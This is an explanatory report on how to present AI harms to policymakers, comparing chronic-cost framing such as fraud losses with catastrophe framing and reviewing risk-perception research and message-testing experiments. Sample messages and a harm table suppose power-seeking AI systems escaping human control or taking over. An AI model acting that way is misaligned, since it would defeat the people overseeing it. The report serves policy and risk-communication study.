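# Chronic Cost or Catastrophe: How to Present AI Harms to Policymakers

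## What are the two ways of presenting AI harm, and how can they be compared?

People who want governments to regulate AI present its harms in two ways. Some describe losses that are already happening, such as fraud, lost jobs or biased loan decisions. Others describe a disaster that may never happen, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over very capable AI systems. The worst such disasters would cause human extinction or permanently and severely damage humanity's prospects, and the risk of one is called an existential risk.

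In 2023, when well-known AI scientists were warning of existential risk, an editorial in the journal *Nature* told them to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price thought this dismissal was almost reckless. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defended the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

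That quarrel was about which danger deserves attention. Which presentation is more likely to get a government to act is a separate, empirical question. Few researchers have compared the two directly, and even fewer have tested them on policymakers.

### The two frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that puts some part of it in front. The chronic cost frame presents AI harm as a continuing loss that someone can count: money, jobs or injuries per year. A short message in this frame might run:

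> Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-related fraud and other online crime in 2025. They will lose more next year unless Congress acts.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center logged 22,364 complaints with an AI element in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). The center also gave AI its own section for the first time in its 25 years. The losses are about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total cybercrime losses that HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports from the same source. The AI figure is open to dispute because it covers only what victims reported. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud for the year at $6.3 billion, about seven times as much, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online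 Scams & Crimes* (2026).

The catastrophe frame presents AI harm as a possible disaster of extreme size, up to human extinction:

> AI systems that seek power could escape human control and kill everyone. Congress should act before anyone builds them.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses a very similar sentence to illustrate one ordinary sense of the word "risk", an unwanted event that may occur: "AI systems exhibiting power-seeking behavior pose a major existential risk to humanity."

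The fraud message has a number, a period and a source that a skeptical staffer can look up. The extinction message has none of these. An advocate could add a probability or a date, and that added claim could then turn out wrong.

Much real advocacy fits neither sample. For example, "Criminals are using AI to rob your grandparents" describes harm happening now but gives no figure. This report calls any message about current harm, with or without a figure, a present-harm message. Most experiments on AI warnings test present-harm messages rather than a true chronic cost frame, so their results bear on that frame only indirectly.

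### Stressing different facts, or rewording one fact

Political communication researchers distinguish two kinds of framing, and *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the current definitions. Equivalence frames state the same fact in logically equivalent ways, such as "two-thirds of people win" and "one-third of people lose." Changing the scale also counts, as when a loss of $893 million a year is given as about $2.4 million a day. Emphasis frames highlight different aspects of an issue, such as the moral consequences of homelessness or its cost to emergency services. Two emphasis frames may both be true, and neither can be derived from the other.

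The chronic cost frame and the catastrophe frame are emphasis frames, as are about nine in ten frames tested in political framing experiments, by a count that Brugman made with a colleague. The standard complaint about such experiments is that when two messages contain different facts, a difference in their effect may come from the facts. The two samples above differ in topic, victim, culprit, timing and size, and in how believable a reader finds them. If the fraud message is more persuasive, the reason may be that readers respond more to countable losses, or just that they hate swindlers.

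Some scholars have therefore wanted to drop emphasis frames altogether, but there are decent reasons to keep them. Politicians choose which facts to present, so an experiment that only reworded sentences would miss most of what they do. Rewording can also add information, because a speaker who says "two-thirds support it" has hinted at a preference. An emphasis experiment can show an advocate which of two finished messages works better, but it can't show why unless the researchers vary one feature at a time.

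### Equal expected losses

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In Kasirzadeh's example, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and an average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

One larger harm might be a certain loss of $2 billion every year. Another might be a disaster that costs $2 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year. The disaster is a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. Its expected loss is $2 trillion × 0.001 = $2 billion a year, the same as the certain loss. If the odds stay constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%.

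| | Steady loss | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss in any year | 100% | 0.1% |
| Size of loss when it comes | $2 billion | $2 trillion |
| Expected loss over ten years | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of nothing visible in ten years | 0% | 99.0% |
| Chance of nothing visible in a century | 0% | 90.5% |

An advocate who warns of a rare disaster and gives exactly the right probability will almost certainly not see it happen within any politician's career. Its absence is also very weak evidence against the warning. Suppose a legislator starts out evenly split between believing that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and believing that it is zero. After ten years without a disaster, the legislator should still give the first view a 49.7% probability. If the advocate had claimed a yearly risk of 1 in 10, the same ten years would have cut the probability of that view from 50% to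 about 26%. Uneventful years therefore test a warning of high risk much faster than a warning of low risk. Only evidence about audiences can show whether they take this difference into account after a false alarm (a warning that no event follows).

The two harms have the same expected loss but are different risks. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which deals with nuclear safety, the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick (1981) defined risk as the full list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare, very damaging event with a frequent, mild one, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred a curve showing, for each amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. For the steady loss, the curve stays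 at 100% up to $2 billion and then drops to zero. For the rare disaster, it stays at 0.1% up to $2 trillion. The areas under the two curves are equal, but their shapes are very different.

An advocate could also describe the rare disaster as "costing $2 billion a year on average". The arithmetic is correct, but the phrase makes the disaster sound like a chronic cost, even though no single year will show a $2 billion loss.

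The example assumes an agreed probability, which the AI debate lacks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on, and that forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. If the 1 in 1,000 figure could be off by a factor of ten either way, the expected loss could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion a year.

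Price answers that rough, contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk near 1 in 100. Price grants that it is generally reasonable to worry that people could justify forbidding anything by imagining a big enough disaster, however improbable, but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it doesn't provide the probability needed to compare expected losses, and there is no agreed measure of how large a loss extinction would be.

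### Four features that people run together

Arguments about "present" and "future" AI harm are usually about more than timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, and how certain and extreme those effects are. Mixing these meanings can lead people to answer the wrong claim. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument was about how large the harm could be, and did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

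A comparison of messages to policymakers should consider separately whether the harm is present or future, whether anyone has counted it, whether it builds gradually or strikes suddenly, and whether its size is bounded or extreme. Grey and Segerie (2025) offer a workable scale for size in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential.

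| Harm | Time | Figure | Pace | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | Present | Counted | Gradual | Bounded |
| Biased lending decisions | Present | Mostly uncounted | Gradual | Bounded |
| Forecast of jobs lost to AI by a set year | Future | Counted, as a projection | Gradual | Bounded |
| Market crash set off by trading software | Future | Uncounted until it happens | Sudden | Bounded |
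| Takeover by a superintelligent system | Future | Uncounted | Sudden | Extreme |
| Slow weakening of institutions, then collapse | Starts in the present | Mostly uncounted | Gradual, then sudden | Extreme |

The chronic cost frame requires a continuing loss and a count. The catastrophe frame requires extreme size. People tend to add the other features out of habit. An experiment that compares the fraud row with the takeover row changes all four features at once, so its result can't be attributed to any one of them.

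### How a gradual harm can end in catastrophe

The last row of the table comes from Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. The accumulative route is a series of many smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

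She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public discussion, and insecure household devices give attackers a way into critical infrastructure. None of these threatens civilization on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments busy with domestic problems can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

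The scenario is a thought experiment, which shows that the route is coherent but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and she cites how fast COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence that they become permanent, since the world recovered. Narayanan and Kapoor adopt her distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay and consider slow social damage the more important concern, but doubt it would be existential. Grey and Segerie note an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

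Even so, the distinction discourages people from treating "happening now" and "could end in disaster" as opposites. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise proposes ways in which existing systems could add to existential risk from other sources. An advocate can truthfully open with this year's fraud losses and then say where years of such losses might lead. This message uses both frames, so a researcher would be wrong to classify it only as "present harm" because of its first sentence.

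The two routes also call for different policies. Kasirzadeh pairs the decisive route with central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and the accumulative route with many sectoral bodies that watch for damage building up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these policies can conflict, because restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market and make ordinary harms worse. A fair test of two frames therefore has to use the same policy for both. Otherwise a frame may seem more persuasive only because its audience preferred the policy presented with it.

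### What counts as success

A message can draw attention to an issue without winning support for a policy or leading people to act, so these outcomes should be measured separately. Attention is the least demanding measure. It includes salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think matter. The next measure is stated support, or whether people say they favor a given policy. Saying so in a survey takes little effort, so a third measure should cover action that requires money, time or political risk. A citizen might donate or spend an afternoon at a legislator's office, while a legislator might sponsor a bill, fund an agency or vote against a donor's wishes.

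The remaining two measures can only be assessed over time. Support is durable if it lasts for months and survives counterarguments, a change of government and a failed prediction. Credibility after an error is whether the audience still believes a speaker whose figure proved wrong or whose predicted disaster didn't happen. The two frames are prone to different errors. A chronic cost estimate can be too high or include losses that AI didn't cause, while a catastrophe warning can predict a disaster that doesn't happen by the date given.

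Results from the public do not carry over to legislators on any of these measures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which reading about existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about current harms. The review treats this as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. This caution is right because a survey respondent can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a committee that uses its hearing to discuss extinction has no time left in it for fraud.

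Legislators also have to defend their decisions to people who reject the premise. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they trace part of the opposition to California's 2024 AI safety bill to this objection. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others, in their experience, were scholars and advocates of progress who found the justification unconvincing. A legislator who fully believes a warning may still decline to vote for a law based on it, because the people who would have to live under that law do not believe the warning.

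## Why do a steady loss and a rare disaster of equal size feel different?

Two harms with the same expected loss can feel very different, because few people judge danger by multiplying its probability by its severity. In psychological studies since the 1970s, people have said they dread rare disasters more, but when they had to choose, they often dealt with the surer loss first. Most participants were students or ordinary citizens, and none of the experiments below tested messages about AI.

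### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales. One scale ran from "chronic", for a risk that kills people one at a time, to "catastrophic", for a risk that kills many at once. The ratings clustered into two factors. The first, dread, is high for risks that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for risks that are new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood.

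Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 participants recruited online in 2013. They found the same two factors, but dread had more influence than before. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64, compared with 56 for smoking and 50 for motor vehicles, although cars kill far more people every year than nuclear power does.

AI was not on the list, but an AI takeover has nearly every feature that raises both ratings, while online fraud is familiar, rarely fatal, and affects one victim at a time. The catastrophe frame should therefore arouse stronger feelings than the chronic cost frame. Those feelings are not necessarily a mistake. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) simulated populations over time and found that a disaster that killed many people at once did more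 lasting damage to population size than the same number of deaths spread over years.

### Choosing between equal expected losses

Ratings of dread measure what frightens people, but not which risks they would act against first. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews experiments that asked people to choose, as a social planner, between risks with the same expected number of deaths.

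The most famous experiment is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem from 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. Under one program, 400 people die for certain. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. With this wording, 78% of participants took the gamble. When the same programs were described by the number of lives saved, 72% preferred to save 200 people for certain. Fischhoff later varied the numbers and probabilities but still described the outcomes as deaths, and at least 70% took the gamble in every version.

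In 13 of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, people accepted the risk of many simultaneous deaths in return for a chance of none. They avoided that risk in only three, and the other three results were mixed, including one from a sample of experts. The choices were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about extinction. Still, they are evidence against the common assumption that people will pay extra to avoid a catastrophe.

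Rheinberger and Treich discuss a thought experiment in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three environmental problems, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Sunstein would give the first problem priority, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He worried that governments would often put it last.

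Insurance studies give that worry some support. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), by Slovic and colleagues, reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against a loss whose probability is below some threshold. The insurance researcher Michael Theil later re-examined the preference and got contrasting results, so it may depend on how the experimenter states the odds.

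### Vivid outcomes and available examples

Sunstein also made what looks like the opposite claim. In 2002 he gave the name "probability neglect" to people's tendency, when an outcome arouses strong emotion, to react to how bad it is and ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which the odds had a large effect on what people would pay to avoid losing money but very little effect on what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. They would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%.

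The two claims are compatible if people sometimes dismiss an unlikely risk and sometimes ignore how unlikely it is. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman wrote that people shrug off such a risk when it arouses little outrage and they focus on its low probability. If the outcome is vivid enough, they may forget the probability instead. A catastrophe message could therefore get a very large response or almost none, depending on whether its audience can picture the disaster.

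An event also seems more common when examples of it come easily to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in 1973. In one of their experiments, participants heard a list that mixed famous names of one sex with slightly more, but less famous, names of the other. When asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 of 99 wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI and reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. People have no past case of human extinction to remember, only films. Availability therefore helps messages about present harm that feature a memorable victim, but it may not help a true chronic cost frame, because an annual loss figure is not memorable either.

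### Why larger death tolls add little feeling

People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, which researchers call psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued the aid more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, told participants that a disease, an earthquake or a factory accident would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town, and asked how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, fear rose by 1.4 points between 10 and 100 deaths but did not rise between 100 and 1,000. When other participants named the death toll that would frighten them most, the median answer was 100.

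Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think that fear levels off because 100 people is about the size of a person's social circle. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the plateau itself, since the size of participants' social circles barely correlated with the toll they named. They also distinguish this plateau from numbing toward strangers.

For money, unlike deaths, participants expected to be clearly more upset at losing 1,000 euros than 100. This was their own money, so the result does not show that a legislator feels the difference between national losses of $2 billion and $20 billion. The results for deaths suggest that an advocate gains less than expected by raising a predicted toll from millions of people to everyone. However, the experiments stopped at 1,000 deaths, and extinction may strike people as a different kind of loss.

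### Odds people read and odds they live with

People treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. When people read that they can either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, most accept the sure loss, as if the 10% chance were higher than it is. When they learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results, most take the gamble. Part of the reason is that someone who presses the risky button ten times has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never seeing the loss. In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev found that people who made hundreds of such choices also gave rare events too little weight.

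Given this difference, a vivid warning should work at first and then lose its effect. A legislator who hears about a possible AI disaster has only the description to go on, and may give a small probability too much weight. Each year without a disaster then adds experience of nothing happening. Warnings about a steady loss are easier to sustain, because every year brings new victims and a new total. But people also learn to live with familiar risks and think about them calmly, which weakens these warnings too.

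*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) is the closest laboratory test. It pooled seven experiments in which 841 students chose a house in one of three simulated villages, 400 times in a row. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck once in 100 rounds on average and damaged 90% of the houses. In the third, one struck once in 10 rounds on average and damaged 9%. The risk to any one house was therefore 0.9% per round in both dangerous villages, and those odds stayed on the screen throughout.

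Students moved away more readily after a large disaster than after a small one, but over the whole game they chose the two dangerous villages about equally often. In the half with milder damage, they chose the village with rare, large disasters 30% of the time and the one with frequent, small disasters 29% of the time. When damage was heavier, the shares were 23% and 25%. The safe village then paid more on average, yet students chose a dangerous one in nearly half of those rounds. They were playing for small sums, and nobody has run the equivalent test on officials over several years.

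Warnings can even backfire by drawing attention to a behavior that people would not otherwise have considered. *Warning* (2026) reports experiments on this effect with risky clicks, danger zones and misinformation. If the behavior is usually beneficial and seldom causes a loss, people do it more as they gain experience. Using and building AI are also usually beneficial, so a similar pattern is plausible there.

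### Do frightening messages persuade?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 independent samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. On average, the more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. This effect is modest, since a random person from the frightened group would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

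The comparison groups saw a milder threat, a neutral message or nothing, so the average does not show whether fear works better than a good cost estimate. About four-fifths of the samples were about health, and the participants' average age was 23. For the 13 samples on the environment or society, the effect was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45.

In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though the estimate was imprecise. Messages were more effective when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work (0.43) than when they said neither (0.21). Fear appeals also worked better for one-time actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21). A vote on a bill is a one-time action, while defending an agency's budget every year is a repeated one, so fear appeals may be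 more useful for passing a law than for maintaining it.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a newer meta-analysis of 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants, found that fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were able to do it made no difference. This suggests that explaining how a particular law reduces the danger would be more useful to a policymaker than encouragement to act.

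Peters, Ruiter and Kok, who are critics of fear appeals, applied a stricter test in *Threatening communication* (2013), including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behavior. In the six that qualified, the threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without an efficacy statement still had a positive effect, though a smaller one. Both results favor pairing an AI warning with a remedy that the audience believes in. This is harder to do for loss of control than for fraud.

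### Three proposed barriers to extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction face three psychological barriers: people avoid thoughts of death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers outside their own experience.

The argument about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that people respond to reminders of death by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail in a hypothetical prostitution case. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. Experiments on public officials are rare, but this one tested how harshly judges enforced a rule and didn't test whether they would avoid a warning.

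Replications have cast doubt on terror management theory. The Many Labs 4 project tried to reproduce a classic 1994 finding that thinking about death makes Americans favor a pro-American writer over a critic. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, it found no such effect, even where the original authors had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory replied that the analysis had departed from its preregistered plan and included samples that were too small. The general claim is now too disputed to treat as an established law of communication.

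Fear appeals offer a more direct test, since 89 of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected used messages containing the word "death". The researchers tested three predictions from terror management theory and found support for none. There was some evidence of avoidance on the day people saw the message, when the effect was 0.16 if it mentioned death and 0.34 if it did not. But the messages that mentioned death persuaded people on average, and more than two weeks later their effect was 0.35.

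People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is much better established. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people who extend a fast-growing series by intuition guess far too low, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work that found the bias even in educated people who know about it. This bias could make a forecast of rapidly self-improving AI seem absurd. But a warning that AI could kill everyone need not mention growth rates, and the same bias would lead people to underestimate fraud losses that double every year.

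Trippenbach and colleagues support their claim about personal relevance with the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. But people can remember a message without believing it or acting on it. The fear appeal data are better evidence for the claim. Messages that stressed both the severity of a threat and the recipient's own risk had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for severity alone. Extinction would kill the reader too, but a message that only describes the end of humanity may not mention the reader's own risk.

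An explanation based on these barriers also has to account for the people whom extinction warnings did move. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusually able to engage with such messages. That may be true, but they offer it as a question for further research. Existential risk came last in their message test, which could be due to any of the three barriers or to disbelief.

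## Which AI warnings move the public when they are tested side by side?

Human extinction came last in the two tests that ranked AI harms against one another. Yet people who had just read extinction warnings worried more about an AI catastrophe, and in one experiment they also wanted more regulation. These results are compatible because a warning can rank below other warnings and still have more effect than no warning.

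Participants were members of the public, mostly in the United States and Britain, and nearly all answered right after seeing the messages.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Critics of the catastrophe frame have long worried that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

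Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more overall. Hoes, one of the two researchers, told the University of Zurich, where both work, that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less watchful about current ones.

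The sample was large, and the result is good evidence against the simplest kind of distraction, in which a frightened reader stops caring about biased hiring software. However, each participant saw only a few headlines, and a year of front pages about extinction might have a different effect. The main results are about concern, so they do not show which headlines would do more to help a bill pass.

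### Ranking the harms

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find the best AI harm for an advocate to talk about with only one minute of someone's attention. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The survey used best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff, to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message came up about three times per person (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3), or roughly 3,500 times in all.

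In its simplest form, the score for a message is

> (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

The score runs from −1, for a message that everyone always rejects, to +1, for one that everyone always prefers. Best-worst scaling forces people to choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking them to rate each one from 1 to 10, because many people give high ratings to everything.

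However, the scores are only relative. If one person would rate four messages 90, 89, 88 and 87 out of 100, and another would rate them 60, 30, 20 and 0, both would still choose the same best and worst messages, so their answers would be identical. Every question also produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero, however good or bad they are. A message's score also depends on which messages it is compared with. If the researchers had replaced the jobs messages with three terrible ones, the extinction messages would have scored higher even if nobody's opinion of extinction had changed.

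Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Existential risk had the lowest average score. The paper's abstract describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than warnings about existential risk, though their score was modest and came mainly from Trump voters and the oldest participants. Both themes involve catastrophe, so the size of the disaster can't by itself explain the low score for extinction. The weapons warnings may have done better because people already know such weapons exist and can imagine who would use them. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion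 because its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. They also suspect that worries about global security at the time of their test raised the weapons scores.

Being close to everyday life was not enough to make a harm persuasive either. Participants tended to pick the inequality and mental health messages as least persuasive. One mental health message did especially badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the mental health theme's average was about zero. With only three messages per theme, one awkward sentence can change a theme's score a lot.

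The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. They worry about extinction themselves and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they are unlikely to have been looking for reasons to dismiss the risk. But the test had no control group, so it can't show that even the winning messages made anyone more likely to act.

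The other ranking comes from Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements. In March 2026 it reported a preregistered, randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, gives these scores on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
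| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The post gives the scores but not the formula or percentages behind them. Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the Lab probably set the best performer at 100 and scaled the others to match. If so, the score of 14 means that the extinction message had about 14% of the top message's effect, not that 14% of people would act on it. The scores would be 100 and 14 if the environmental message raised willingness to act by 7 points and the extinction message raised it by 1 point. They would be the same if the increases were only 0.7 and 0.1 points, which would hardly matter to a campaign.

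The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter of participants had signed it by the end. Signing is a better measure than stated willingness, but the post gives only the total, so readers can't tell which harm persuaded people or how many would have signed anyway. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website for funding research projects, the Lab planned eight experimental conditions, with petition signing as one possible outcome. If it kept to that plan, it could compare the signing rates for each harm, which would be more useful than the index.

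The proposal lists the Lab's recent funders, including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The money was for the Lab's general costs and its work on AI safety, climate and animal rights movements, so the list does not show who paid for this trial.

There is some reason to doubt the post's account of other people's research. It attributes three psychological barriers to Trippenbach and colleagues but misstates the third as the need for a story with a hero and a victim. In the paper, the third barrier is the difficulty of relating to dangers outside one's own experience. The post also reports, citing the Seismic Foundation, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same foundation's 2025 survey as evidence that this concern was steady at around 60%.

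Still, the two rankings agree about extinction despite their different countries and methods, but they agree much less about what should replace it. Jobs won easily in the American test but scored 58 in the British one, where environmental harm won. Environmental harm was not among the American themes, and "children" was not the same theme as "relationships". An advocate can't assume that the winner from either list would win elsewhere.

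### Extinction warnings compared with no warning

A ranking can't show whether the message in last place does any good. For that, researchers need a group that sees no warning.

One experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk from AI with a control. All three messages raised people's perception of the risk, the fearful one most. All three also increased support for regulating AI, the hopeful one most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. Fear had its clearest policy effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Both fear and hope made people more likely to look for information about AI risks and to discuss them.

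This fits research on fear appeals in other fields, where frightening messages work better when people believe in the remedy. It also weakens the claim that most people can't engage with a warning of extinction. Policy support varied with how the researchers presented the same disaster, so an extinction message that does badly in one test may have been poorly presented. But none of the messages was about present harm, so the experiment didn't test whether a hopeful extinction message would beat a good message about jobs.

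People can also become more worried after hearing a long argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes. Questions from the audience followed.

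About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. On average, they put the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, at 50.5% before and 56.9% after. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and the rest did not change it.

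The Harvard survey's respondents had chosen to attend an evening talk on extinction, and they were already far more worried than most. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%. The Harvard survey had no control group, the speaker was its co-author, and people who have just heard an argument may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. It is decent evidence that an interested audience will listen to the extinction argument for an hour, but it provides very little evidence about people who would never have come.

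### From opinion to signature

Messages about job losses have had a more demanding test. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three fictitious political statements about automation and AI, or none. The Province of Bolzano in Italy funded the work, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays one author's salary.

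The pessimistic statement predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one combined the two. In the group that read nothing, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The statements changed people's answers by the following number of percentage points:

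| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

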